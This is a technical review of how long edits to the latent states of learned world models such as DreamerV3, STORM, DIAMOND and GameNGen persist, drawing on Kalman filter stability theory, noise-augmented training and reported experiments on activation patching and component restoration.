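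Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran this kind of control on the two-object model. Before editing the state, they gave the model an observation with a changed velocity and confirmed that it could carry the new velocity forward. A single edit to the state then redirected the next 12 imagined steps, so models do not always correct such edits. But Liu and Chen had trained the model on both ordinary and altered trajectories, which may have made it unusually good at continuing from an altered state.

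A model can predict accurately without tracking every important detail. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear versions of a design that predicts its next latent without reconstructing the image. The system in the proof has a stable part, which evolves on its own, and an unstable part, which grows unless it is controlled. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its next latent perfectly. It can also satisfy the training term meant to stop it from discarding information, because that term only requires the latents to be well spread out. A controller could then bring the latent to zero while the physical system diverges.

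This construction does not apply directly to Dreamer, whose loss also rewards reconstructing the observation. But *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that high reward did not imply faithful latent dynamics in three latent world models, particularly when they learned from images.

### Imagined rollouts that drift towards the familiar

Berger and colleagues offer evidence that RSSM rollouts converge on familiar trajectories. They trained one RSSM with a Gaussian latent and one with a categorical latent, as in DreamerV3, on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker move. Each model was trained five times per task, with different random seeds.

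To find unfamiliar states, Berger and colleagues trained five extra networks to predict the next state and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Such networks tend to disagree more where training data were scarce. For each seed and task, they picked the ten states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most from a large collection of 50-step rollouts. They then ran the model for 50 imagined steps from each state, ten times, with the policy choosing the actions.

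From the unfamiliar starts, uncertainty began high and quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts, while the physical error grew. Berger and colleagues measured this error by decoding the body's position from the latent and comparing it with the position the real simulator reached from the same start with the same actions. The error also grew from familiar starts, where uncertainty stayed low throughout. Low disagreement between the networks therefore indicated that the next step resembled the training data, but not that the rollout was still accurate.

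To see where the rollouts went, they took the best training run for each task, projected its states onto two dimensions and plotted the direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main streams of movement. By contrast, a model that predicts body positions directly, without a learned latent, became unstable from an unfamiliar start on a similar cheetah task.

The models also predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. This comparison covered rollouts from 1,000 random starts per seed, so the bias was not limited to unfamiliar states. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are also the ones where the agent performs well, which seems plausible because a successful agent collects much of its data while performing well. The direction of the bias may depend on the task. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a world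 model for driving assigned too much probability to extreme negative rewards, such as those for collisions.

The evidence for attractors is qualitative, and Berger and colleagues describe it as observations, not definitive findings. Two trajectories that appear to merge in a two-dimensional projection can still be far apart in the full state. Some of the fall in uncertainty would be expected even without attractors, because states chosen for their extreme uncertainty are usually followed by less extreme ones. The physical error does not depend on the projection and shows that the rollout was wrong, but it does not show where the rollout was heading.

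Berger and colleagues selected unfamiliar states from the models' own rollouts and did not edit any, so applying their result to edited latents is an inference. The inference is most reasonable for an edit that takes the state off-distribution, since such a state also lies outside the well-supported regions. It is weaker for an edit that copies a state from another ordinary run, because that state is already familiar. An edit may also create a mismatch between the memory and the latent, which the selected states need not have.

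Even so, the result means that a plausible, low-uncertainty rollout does not show that the model's predictions reflect an edit. Suppose a researcher edits the cheetah's state so that it lies on its back, and the next 50 imagined frames show it running smoothly, with low uncertainty and high predicted reward. The cheetah may have righted itself, as it would have in the real simulator, or the rollout may have drifted back to ordinary running because that was common in training. A better check is to put the simulator in the state the edit was meant to represent, run the same actions, and compare the results.

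### Training that teaches recovery

Video world models have a related problem, and the usual remedy may also cause them to correct edits. Many of these models generate each frame from earlier frames. The earlier frames are real during training, but in use the model generates them itself, so small errors accumulate. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A common remedy is to corrupt the earlier frames during training and still train the model to predict a clean next frame.

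Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues used this approach in GameNGen, a model that simulates the video game DOOM (*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, 2024). GameNGen generates each frame by diffusion, starting with noise and removing it in several steps, and uses the previous 64 frames and actions as context. During training, the researchers added random amounts of Gaussian noise to the context frames and gave the model the noise level as an input. Without this added noise, image quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 generated frames, whereas people could play the version trained with it for several minutes.

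A short calculation shows how such training can make a model resist edits. Suppose that a model minimises squared error, that $y$ is the clean target, and that $\epsilon$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry of the input. For small noise,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(s+\epsilon) - y\|^2 \approx \|F(s) - y\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. Training on noisy inputs with clean targets therefore works like a penalty on the Jacobian. It reduces the model's sensitivity to its history except where that sensitivity improves prediction enough to be worth the cost. An edit in a direction that matters little for prediction will then fade faster.

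To see how GameNGen responds to edited frames, Valevski and colleagues changed a frame in a picture editor, filled the model's whole history with copies of it and let the model continue. They report that the model ignored small local changes, which they attribute to the noise augmentation in its training, but often integrated larger ones. When they pasted a monster into a level where it did not belong, it often moved, shot at the player and caused damage. They call these experiments preliminary and do not report trying the same changes on a model trained without noise, so their explanation for the ignored changes is untested.

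It makes sense for a model trained to remove noise to treat small and large changes differently when the world has distinct alternatives. Suppose that a feature is either 0 (no monster) or 1 (monster), with equal probability, and that the history shows it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25. If the history shows $y$, the best estimate of the feature is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-8(2y-1)}} .$$

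An edit that raises $y$ from 0 to 0.2 produces an estimate of 0.01, so the edit has almost no effect, but an edit that raises $y$ to 0.8 produces an estimate of 0.99, which is almost a full change to 1. The model moves the edited value toward the nearest familiar one, which may be the original value or a new one.

Gaussian noise only roughly imitates a model's errors, as *Causal-rCM* (2026) points out, so later methods use the model's own errors. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate its own history during training and applies the loss to the whole resulting video. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) records the model's errors and adds them to clean inputs, and *AlayaWorld* (2026) uses a similar store of errors to train an interactive world model.

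Training a model to correct errors in its history can make it less faithful to that history. In *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add some noise to each real frame and have the model restore it, so that the history contains the kinds of error the model makes, while the training target is still the real video. With little noise, the restored frames stay close to the originals, so the model learns to follow its history and errors can accumulate. More noise teaches the model to correct errors more freely, but the content of the video may drift. They mostly use low to moderate noise and report that errors level off instead of compounding. An edit also makes the history differ from what the model expects, so a setting that favours correction should make the edit's effect fade sooner.

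However, edits may not resemble the errors a model sees in training. Generated video typically suffers from blurring and colour shifts, while a pasted monster is sharp and coherent, so a model could learn to remove blur and still preserve the monster. Models also don't fully recover from the typical errors. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring persist even in models trained on their own histories.

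No published experiment seems to have tested whether this training makes a video model undo edits to its internal activations. Valevski and colleagues edited frames. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of hardware faults, comes closer to an internal edit. It injected errors partway through the denoising of an image and found that the affected pixel values moved back towards their original course, often completely when the error was small. But this happens while the model generates one image, and it may simply reflect that diffusion models learn to remove noise at every step. *RolloutFaith* (2026) edits internal states in the diffusion world model DIAMOND, as well as in DreamerV3 and STORM, and measures how much of each edit's benefit lasts. However, it compares editing methods, not models trained with clean and corrupted histories. A direct test would train the same video model both ways, make the same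 internal edits in each version, and compare how quickly they fade.

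## Correction by new observations

While an agent is acting, new observations can contradict an edit. Suppose the camera shows a ball on the left and a researcher overwrites the latent to encode a ball on the right. The next image shows the ball on the left again. The model now has both its own prediction, which includes the edit, and the image. Engineers use the term filtering for combining a prediction with a new measurement. A filter keeps an estimate of a quantity it cannot measure exactly, predicts how that quantity will change, and moves each prediction part of the way towards the new measurement.

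A filter stores its current estimate but no record of where the estimate came from. It therefore treats an edit to the estimate like an error, and new measurements reduce the effect of either.

### An edit in a Kalman filter

The simplest example has one hidden number $x_t$ and one noisy sensor reading $y_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t .$$

The process noise $w_t$ has variance $Q$ and the sensor noise $v_t$ has variance $R$. If both are Gaussian, the Kalman filter gives the most accurate estimate possible. It multiplies its last estimate $m_t$ by $A$ to get a prediction, then corrects the prediction by a fraction $K$ of its error:

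$$m_{t+1} = A\,m_t + K\,(y_{t+1} - A\,m_t) = (1-K)\,A\,m_t + K\,y_{t+1}.$$

Now run two copies of the filter on the same readings and add an edit $\delta_t$ to the estimate of one. The term $K\,y_{t+1}$ is the same in both copies, so it cancels when we subtract them:

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-K)\,A\,\delta_t .$$

Without observations the factor would be $A$ alone, as in an imagined rollout. Observations contribute the factor $1-K$.

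The fraction $K$, called the gain, depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the sensor. If $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error, then $K = P/(P+R)$. After many steps $P$ settles at a value that satisfies $P = A^2(1-K)P + Q$. With $A = 1$ and $Q = 1$ this becomes $P^2 - P - R = 0$, so $P = \tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{1+4R}\,\big)$.

| Sensor noise $R$ | $P$ | Gain $K$ | Edit left after 1 step | After 3 steps | Half-life |
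|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.618 | 38% | 6% | under one step |
| 100 | 10.51 | 0.095 | 90% | 74% | about seven steps |

With the poor sensor, a single reading carries little information, so the filter relies mostly on its prediction, which contains the edit. Observations can also remove an edit that would otherwise grow. If $A = 1.1$ and both noise variances are 1, an edit grows by 10% per step without observations, but with them it shrinks to 40% of its previous size at each step.

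### When a filter forgets

Mathematicians call this property filter stability, or forgetting of the initial condition. *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability* (2018) defines a filter as stable if it eventually corrects a wrong initial estimate as measurements arrive. An edit amounts to a wrong start in the middle of a run, so theorems about filter stability also apply to edits, as long as the edited and unedited filters receive the same measurements.

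For linear systems the main condition is detectability, which requires differences to die out on their own in any direction of the state that never influences the measurements. *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) describes it as requiring observations strong enough to compensate for instability in the dynamics. A second condition, stabilizability, requires noise to keep disturbing every direction that would not settle on its own. When both hold, Kalman filters with different starting estimates converge exponentially, according to a theorem restated in *Error Analysis for the Linear Feedback Particle Filter* (2017).

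Without the second condition, an edit can fade much more slowly. Suppose that $x$ never changes, so $A = 1$ and $Q = 0$, and that the filter starts with no information about it. The estimate is then the average of all readings so far. An edit made after $n$ readings shrinks to $n/(n+k)$ of its size after $k$ more, so an edit made after 10 readings halves after 10 more, and one made after 1,000 halves after 1,000 more. If the filter instead starts with zero variance in its estimate of $x$, its gain is always zero and an edit never fades.

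Rawlings, Quah and Müller (2026), in *On asymptotic stability of the time-varying Kalman filter for unstabilizable linear systems*, prove a general result. The Kalman filter forgets its starting estimate if and only if two conditions hold. The system must be detectable, and the filter must not start out certain about any direction that noise never disturbs and that does not settle by itself. They warn that this forgetting can be fragile, because in some of these systems a disturbance that shrinks to zero can still drive the estimate ever further from the truth.

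World models are nonlinear, and forgetting is harder to guarantee for nonlinear filters. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022), a thesis that reviews the subject, distinguishes two ways a filter can forget. The hidden process may forget its own past, so the filter does too, or the measurements may be informative enough to correct the filter.

A filter's initial belief can affect its estimates forever, even if the state of the process it tracks soon stops depending on where it started. Suppose a process moves round a ring of states 1 to 4 at random times, and a noiseless sensor reports only whether the state is odd or even. Every move flips the reading, so the filter can detect every move. If it starts with a belief of 70% in state 1 and 30% in state 3, that split moves round the ring with the process and never changes. An edit that changed the split to 50–50 would therefore never fade.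 A noisier sensor would help the edit fade, because the filter could not always detect whether a move had happened, and the two possibilities would gradually mix. *Stability of nonlinear filters in nonmixing case* notes that for the effect of the initial belief to fade, a stronger condition is generally needed, on how thoroughly the process mixes its possible states.

Measurements can correct a filter's wrong belief even if the underlying process never forgets its starting state. In *Observability and nonlinear filtering*, van Handel (2007) calls a system observable if no two starting beliefs give the same measurement statistics. He proves that the filter for such a system forgets a wrong starting belief, as long as that belief did not rule out anything that could be true. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so an edit that makes an exact filter certain of something false may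 be permanent. The theorem mainly covers bounded state spaces, and it doesn't establish how fast the filter forgets.

### The path of an edit through the RSSM

An RSSM divides filtering between its memory $h$ and its latent $z$, and an edit behaves differently in each. An edit to $z_t$ lasts only one step in $z$, because the next posterior does not take $z_t$ as a direct input. If the edit does not change the action or the observation, it persists only through its effect on $h_{t+1}$.

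For small edits we can write this as a pair of equations. (DreamerV3's latents are discrete, so for that model they describe averages at best.) Let $F_h$ and $F_z$ be the sensitivities of the next memory to the current memory and latent, and let $G_q$ be the sensitivity of the posterior to the memory. With the same actions and observations in both copies,

$$\delta h_{t+1} = F_h\,\delta h_t + F_z\,\delta z_t, \qquad \delta z_{t+1} = G_q\,\delta h_{t+1}.$$

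From then on, each step multiplies the edit's trace in the memory by $F_h + F_z G_q$. In imagination, the latent comes from the prior, so the prior's sensitivity $G_p$ replaces $G_q$. Observations help remove an edit only to the extent that they make the latent depend less on the memory.

The Kalman filter is the special case in which $h$ stores only the prediction, so $F_h = 0$, $F_z = A$, $G_p = 1$ and $G_q = 1-K$. The factor is then $A(1-K)$ with observations and $A$ without them, as before.

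A real RSSM's memory also carries over directly from one step to the next, which can slow the correction a great deal. With $F_h = 0.9$, $F_z = 0.1$ and the good sensor's $G_q = 0.382$, the edit is multiplied by $0.9 + 0.038 = 0.938$ at each step. Its half-life is therefore about 11 steps, compared with less than one for the Kalman filter with the same sensor. The latent follows the evidence closely, but it replaces only a tenth of the memory at each step.

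Suppose next that the researcher overwrites $h_t$ before the model samples $z_t$. Both the prior and the posterior read $h_t$, so both shift. In the Kalman case, an edit of 1 moves the prior by 1 and the posterior by $1-K$, which leaves a gap of $K$ between them. The training loss measures this gap as a KL divergence, which a researcher can monitor while the agent runs. A jump after the edit means the observation contradicts the edited memory. If the image doesn't show what the edit changed, the prior and the posterior should shift together and the gap should barely change.

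However, a jump in the gap of less than 1 nat after an edit would be hard to notice, because training ignores gaps below that size and an intact model may show them in ordinary use. Even a complete correction of the latent $z_t$ does not undo an edit to the memory $h_t$, because the policy reads both directly.

### Which edits should last

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the memory as a way to keep information that a single observation may not reveal. An agent in a maze, for instance, has to remember a door behind it that the camera no longer shows. Edits to such information should last longer, because the current image contains nothing that would correct them.

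To see this in the Kalman filter, let the state have a visible part and a hidden part that don't affect each other, with $A = 1$ for both. The sensor measures only the visible part. The filter then has a gain of $K$ for the visible part and zero for the hidden part, so one step changes an edit by

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{\text{visible}}\\ \delta_{\text{hidden}}\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}1-K & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{\text{visible}}\\ \delta_{\text{hidden}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

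The visible edit fades and the hidden one stays at full size.

New observations can correct an edit to something the current image does not show, if later images depend on it. A single frame does not show a ball's velocity, but a wrong velocity soon leads to a wrong position. Suppose that the filter corrects its position by 0.6 of each prediction error and its velocity by 0.3 of the same error (invented gains). An edit adds 1 to the velocity. One step later, the predicted position is off by 1, so the filter reduces the velocity edit to 0.7 and leaves a position error of 0.4. The next prediction is off by 1.1, which reduces the velocity edit to 0.37. A third step reduces it to 0.13, so the filter has removed 87% of the edit without measuring the velocity directly.

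An edit should therefore last only if it does not change the coming observations and the model's own dynamics preserve it. Van Handel's theory precisely describes the changes to a belief that meet the first condition. They do not alter the statistics of the measurements, so no amount of data can reveal them.

Training limits how long such an edit can matter. Dreamer is trained to predict images, rewards and the end of an episode. Training does not favor storing a fact that never influences any of these, so the state may not contain it. The best candidates for a lasting edit are facts that stay hidden for a long time but eventually matter, such as whether that door is locked. An edit to that fact should last until the agent tries the door.

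### Where the comparison with Kalman filters breaks down

A Kalman filter calculates its gain from the known noise in the system. The RSSM's posterior is a neural network, which is not guaranteed to weight the memory and the new image correctly. During training the two mostly agree, because the memory comes from earlier images of the same episode. An edit can make them disagree far more than they did in training, and the network's output is then hard to predict. It might depend only on the image, which would remove the edit at once, or it might be a latent that matches neither the memory nor the image.

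The size of an edit probably matters too, though not in an ordinary Kalman filter, which removes the same fraction of a large edit as of a small one because its gain does not depend on the readings. The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear systems by approximating them as linear around the current estimate. *On the Stability and the Exponential Concentration of Extended Kalman-Bucy filters* (2016) points out that this filter's uncertainty depends on its own state. An edit can therefore change the gain used to correct it. An error in the filter's starting estimate still fades if the process it tracks is stable enough.

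A learned posterior may recover more easily than an exact filter. The RSSM reads the memory and the image together and outputs new probabilities, rather than multiplying its prior by the likelihood of the image as Bayes' rule would, so it can favour a possibility that the prior had nearly ruled out. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior, so neither gives any category of the latent a probability of zero. They did this to prevent spikes in the loss, but it also prevents an edit from making the sampled latent completely certain.

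Some of these differences would make an edit last longer and others would make it fade sooner, so the Kalman numbers are a poor guide to how long an edit to a real RSSM lasts. The broader prediction that visible edits fade faster than hidden ones depends much less on these details.

### Recovery from unfamiliar states

Berger and colleagues provide the closest evidence that observations correct an RSSM. Besides the purely imagined rollouts that drifted towards familiar states, they ran "posterior-informed" rollouts, in which the model inferred its latent from the observations so far at each step and then predicted one step ahead. Both kinds of rollout used the same starting states and the same measure of physical error.

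With observations, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate throughout. From unfamiliar states, the error began high and fell as observations arrived. The RSSM behaved similarly with Gaussian and categorical latents. In imagined rollouts from the same states, without observations, the error grew. Berger and colleagues had picked the most uncertain states they could find, and extreme cases tend to become less extreme by themselves, but this probably doesn't fully explain the fall in error because it should have occurred without observations too. Observations also corrected the reward predictions, which were too high in imagined rollouts.

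As with the attractor finding, applying this result to edited states is an inference. Berger and colleagues plot the fall in error but give no rate, so the speed of recovery cannot be compared with the Kalman examples. The measurement covers only body position, much of which the camera can see, and does not test any fact that the model has to remember.

No one seems to have published an experiment that edits an RSSM's latent, keeps supplying real observations and measures how long the state takes to recover. The experiment would need few resources. A researcher could keep the actions fixed, edit a visible property in one set of runs and a hidden property in another, and fit a half-life to the edit's effect in each set.

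### When the agent acts on the edit

If the actions are fixed, an edit can change only the model, but if the agent chooses its own actions, the edit can also change the world, and correcting the latent does not reverse that change. Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a corridor, and an edit to $z_t$ makes the right-hand branch appear blocked, so the agent turns left. The next image may correct the latent completely, but the agent's true position, which the latent now represents, is in the left-hand corridor. If a gate has closed behind the agent, it cannot go back, and the edit at one time step affects the rest of the episode.

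A cart on a track gives a version with numbers. Each action moves the cart by the chosen amount, and the policy steers it towards zero by moving it by minus half its estimated position. The model knows its own actions, and its filter has the good sensor's gain of 0.618. An edit adds 1 to the estimated position. Let $e_t$ be the resulting error in the estimate and $d_t$ the resulting displacement of the real cart. Then

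$$e_{t+1} = (1-K)\,e_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.5\,(d_t + e_t).$$

| Steps after the edit | Error in the estimate | Displacement of the cart | Difference from the unedited run's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.24 |

After three steps the filter has removed 94% of the error, but the cart is still 0.29 from where it would have been. This policy always steers towards zero, so it will eventually bring the cart back.

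The last column shows the difference between the estimates of an edited and an unedited agent. This difference combines the error in the edited agent's estimate, which fell steadily, with the cart's real displacement. It almost disappears after one step and then grows again, which wrongly suggests that the edit was corrected and then returned. To measure correction alone, a researcher needs a third run in which an unedited copy of the model receives the edited agent's observations and actions. The gap between the edited model and this copy is the error in the estimate, and the gap between the copy and the original unedited run is the edit's effect on the world.

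The theory of filter stability covers only the first of these gaps. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review its extension to systems with actions, where two filters start from different beliefs but receive the same measurements. They caution that results for systems without actions do not carry over directly, because a policy may depend on past measurements in any way.

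One guarantee they give holds whatever the policy. Let $\delta(T)$ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states under the same action, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. Let $\delta(O)$ be the same quantity for the observations. On average, the distance between the two filters' beliefs after a step is at most

$$\big(1-\delta(T)\big)\,\big(2-\delta(O)\big)$$

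times what it was before. With overlaps of 0.7 and 0.5 the factor is $0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.45$, so the beliefs converge quickly. But in a deterministic game, where different states lead to different next states, $\delta(T)$ is zero and the factor is at least 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the filter may still recover because its observations are informative.

An edit can affect whether later observations are informative, because the agent's actions determine what it sees. An agent whose memory wrongly marks a door as locked may never try the door, and so never make the observation that would correct the memory. The edit then lasts as long as the agent acts on it.

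## How long edits to world models last

Attractors and filtering give reasons to expect an edit to fade, but only measurement can show how fast it fades in a trained model. To measure this, a researcher again compares a run edited once with an untouched run that has the same actions and random draws. If $q(h)$ is some property of the prediction $h$ steps after the edit, the edit's persistence at that step is the gap

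$$G(h) = q_{\text{edited}}(h) - q_{\text{untouched}}(h).$$

The edited and unedited runs have to use the same random draws because a model that samples its latent can produce different futures from the same state. With separate draws, that difference would look like a lasting effect of the edit.

The untouched run is needed because imagined predictions get worse over time even without an edit. *RolloutFaith*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues, gives an example from the transformer-based world model STORM on the platform game CoinRun. In the edited frame, the model got 96.4% of the terrain right, compared with 72.2% in the untouched run. Eight steps later, the edited run had fallen to 70.0% and the untouched run to 61.3%. The gap had shrunk from 24.2 points to 8.7, so just over a third of the benefit remained. Comparing the edited run's 70.0% with the untouched run's starting score of 72.2% would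 wrongly suggest that the edit had worn off completely.

Yao and colleagues picked this example, a single edit on one level with one random seed, because the repair and its decline were easy to see. Across all the CoinRun test events, the same kind of edit in STORM improved the edited frame by an average of 6.2 points and the eighth frame after it by 2.7. The effect in the example is therefore about four times the average, but a similar share of it remains at the eighth frame (36%, compared with 43% across all test events).

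### Why the edited frame is a poor guide

Some experiments measure an edit's effect only on the next prediction. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) edited IRIS, a world model that converts each image to discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. Zhang fitted linear probes for the positions of the ball and paddle in the Atari game Breakout, then shifted the activations midway through the transformer along each probe's direction, $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97 between $|\alpha|$ and the KL divergence from the original prediction. At the largest reported shift, the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions.

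Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The divergence also shows only that the prediction changed, not that the predicted ball moved the intended way. Zhang did not measure how the edit affected later frames.

An edit's immediate and later effects can differ because they depend on different parts of the edit. For a small edit $\delta$, the gain in the edited frame is roughly $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the sensitivity of that frame's quality to each part of the state. The average gain in later frames is roughly $b \cdot \delta$, where $b$ is the corresponding sensitivity for later frames, including the effect of the transitions in between. If $g = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.2, 1)$, the edit $(1, 0)$ improves the edited frame by 1 and later frames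 by an average of 0.2, while the edit $(0, 1)$ leaves the edited frame unchanged and improves later frames by an average of 1.

Yao and colleagues found a mild case of this in DreamerV3 on Crafter, a tile-based survival game. When they patched in activations from real images eight steps out of date, the edited frame got worse by 0.5 points, but the next eight frames improved by 0.4 on average.

Continuous steering doesn't measure persistence either. *Steering robustness into world action models via mechanistic interpretability and optimal control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback steering, which, as Yao and colleagues describe it, applies a correction repeatedly. Repeated corrections can hold a model steady even if each one fades fast. If the model halves any edit at every step and a controller adds 1 each time, the total settles at 2. Three steps after the controller stops,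 0.25 remains.

### One correction and the steps after it

Yao and colleagues compared three world models that carry their state forward in different ways. DreamerV3 carries forward the RSSM's memory and latent, while STORM combines a sampled latent with a transformer's stored history. DIAMOND generates each frame by diffusion from the previous four, running its network three times per frame, and passes no hidden state between frames (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, *Diffusion for World Modeling*, 2024).

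Each model first received real observations and then predicted four frames without them, so its predictions had time to drift. The researchers made one edit while the model produced the next frame, then let it run for eight more steps. They tested 229 events from Crafter, CoinRun and a cart-pole task, with three random seeds each. They scored each prediction against the real frame from 0 to 100, based on correctly drawn tiles in Crafter, correctly drawn terrain in CoinRun, and the overlap between the predicted and real outlines of the cart and pole in the cart-pole task.

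The reference patch replaces an activation with the one that the model computes from real observations. In DreamerV3 and STORM, it replaces the prior's prediction of the latent with a posterior estimate that uses the real image, and leaves the memory unchanged. This is much like letting one observation reach the latent before the model goes back to running without observations. In DIAMOND, it replaces the output of the network's last upsampling block in all three passes. The patch isn't a practical method, because it requires observations that a model doesn't have while imagining, but it shows how much a good edit at that point could achieve.

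The table gives the patch's average gain over the untouched run, in points.

| Model | Task | Edited frame | Average of next 8 | Eighth frame | Eighth as share of edited frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 | 53% |
| DIAMOND | Cart-pole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 | 213% |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 | 19% |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 27% |
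| DreamerV3 | Cart-pole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 175% |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 111% |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 | 24% |
| STORM | Cart-pole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 | 67% |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 43% |

The patch improved the next eight frames in all nine combinations of model and task, but the gain often shrank. Yao and colleagues averaged the gain over the first one, two, four and eight steps after the edit. The average fell as the window grew in five combinations: all three models on Crafter, and DIAMOND and STORM on CoinRun. STORM also lost a third of its gain on the cart-pole task, but most of that loss came in the first step.

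DIAMOND's gain on the cart-pole task more than doubled. The task may explain much of the difference between rows. A small error in a balanced pole's angle grows, so correcting it early prevents a larger one later. In Crafter and CoinRun the view moves with the player, so later frames show tiles or terrain that may not have been part of the edit. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't explain why DreamerV3's gain on CoinRun held steady.

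The models differ in quality, which complicates the comparison. On CoinRun's development levels, DIAMOND's predictions were worse on average than repeating the last real frame, and its gain in the eighth test frame was not clearly above zero. DreamerV3 already drew about 94% of the terrain correctly there, so it had little room to improve.

The gain can also shrink without the edited state returning to its old course. The scores measure how close each run is to the truth, so the gap closes if the two runs become equally wrong in different ways.

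Some of the benefit lasted beyond eight steps. In a follow-up that used one event per episode or level, the average gain over steps 9 to 24 was positive in all nine combinations. It ranged from 0.6 points for DreamerV3 on Crafter to 12.9 points for DIAMOND on the cart-pole task.

All these edits aim to move the model's prediction towards the truth, and the model receives no observations afterwards. The results therefore don't show how long a false edit would last, such as one that adds a platform where there is none. Later observations would close the gap between the edited and unedited runs even if the edit were true, because they would correct the unedited run.

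### Edits without the answer

Yao and colleagues also tested ten editors that had to estimate the correction without the reference activation. Some added an average correction or moved along a probe's direction, while others fit a regression or a small neural network. Over eight steps, the reference patch did better than the best of the ten in eight of the nine combinations.

These editors were trained on only 15 to 36 events per task. Their gain was lower on the test events than on the validation events in 68 of 90 cases, and in 25 of those it went from positive to negative. Most of the editors barely improved the edited frame, so they provide little evidence about how long edits last.

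Probe-based edits, like those in Zhang's experiment, did last in some combinations. On Crafter, one such method improved STORM's edited frame by 2.2 points and the next eight frames by an average of 2.1, but it had no clear effect in STORM on the other two tasks. Yao and colleagues had also considered using Breakout, but an automatic detector found the ball in none of DreamerV3's predicted frames and only 5% of STORM's, so no edit to the ball's position could have shown a lasting benefit.

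A weak edit may be too small or point the wrong way. To tell which, Yao and colleagues rescaled the reference patch to the length of edits made by LoReFT, a method developed for language models that learns what to write into a small subspace of the activation. In STORM on Crafter, the LoReFT edit made the next eight frames worse by 1.1 points, while a reference patch of the same length improved them by 3.4, so the LoReFT edit evidently pointed the wrong way. In DIAMOND on Crafter, the rescaled patch gained only 0.5 points, compared with 10.8 at full length, so the main problem there was that the LoReFT edit was too small.

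The reference patch leads in every case except DreamerV3 on the cart-pole task, where LoReFT improved the next eight frames by 3.2 points and the patch improved them by 0.9. Rescaling the patch to LoReFT's length raised its gain only to 1.2, so size explains little of the difference. LoReFT may do better because the patch supplies an accurate latent but doesn't correct the memory, which has drifted for four steps. LoReFT is trained on the quality of the resulting image, so it can produce a latent that compensates for errors in the memory.

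### Which part of the state carries the edit

Yao and colleagues used component restoration to find out how an edit's effect reaches later frames. They made the edit, let the model run for one step, then restored one part of its state to the value from the unedited run. If the later gain disappeared, that part had been carrying it. Restoring all the parts at once reproduced the unedited run exactly.

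In DreamerV3 and STORM, they restored either the latent or the memory. STORM's memory is the transformer's stored history. In DIAMOND, they restored either the newest frame or the three frames before it. The table shows the average gain of the reference patch over steps 9 to 24 on the cart-pole task.

| Model | Nothing restored | Latent or newest frame restored | Memory or older frames restored |
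|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.9 | −1.2 | 12.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| STORM | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

In DIAMOND, the newest frame carried nearly all of the effect. By the time of the restoration, the frame produced during the edit was one of the three older frames. Keeping that frame did not preserve the gain once the next frame was restored to its unedited value.

In DreamerV3, the edit changed only the latent, but the memory carried its effect. An edited latent has to enter the memory to last. The RSSM's equations then allow the effect to pass directly from one memory to the next or through each new latent. Restoring the latent made little difference, so most of the effect seems to pass directly from memory to memory.

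In STORM, the latent and the stored history each carried about half of the edit's benefit. Restoring them separately to their unedited values lost 3.1 and 2.8 points, which add up to roughly the whole gain of 5.5. Restoring either one also reduced the harm from a LoReFT edit that had made STORM's later Crafter frames worse.

Restoring one part combines an edited value with an untouched one, which could itself disturb the model. Yao and colleagues controlled for this by repeating the procedure with random edits of the same length, but only in three of the nine combinations. The controls clearly support the memory route in DreamerV3 and both routes in STORM on the cart-pole task. For STORM on Crafter, none of the results clearly differed from those with random edits.

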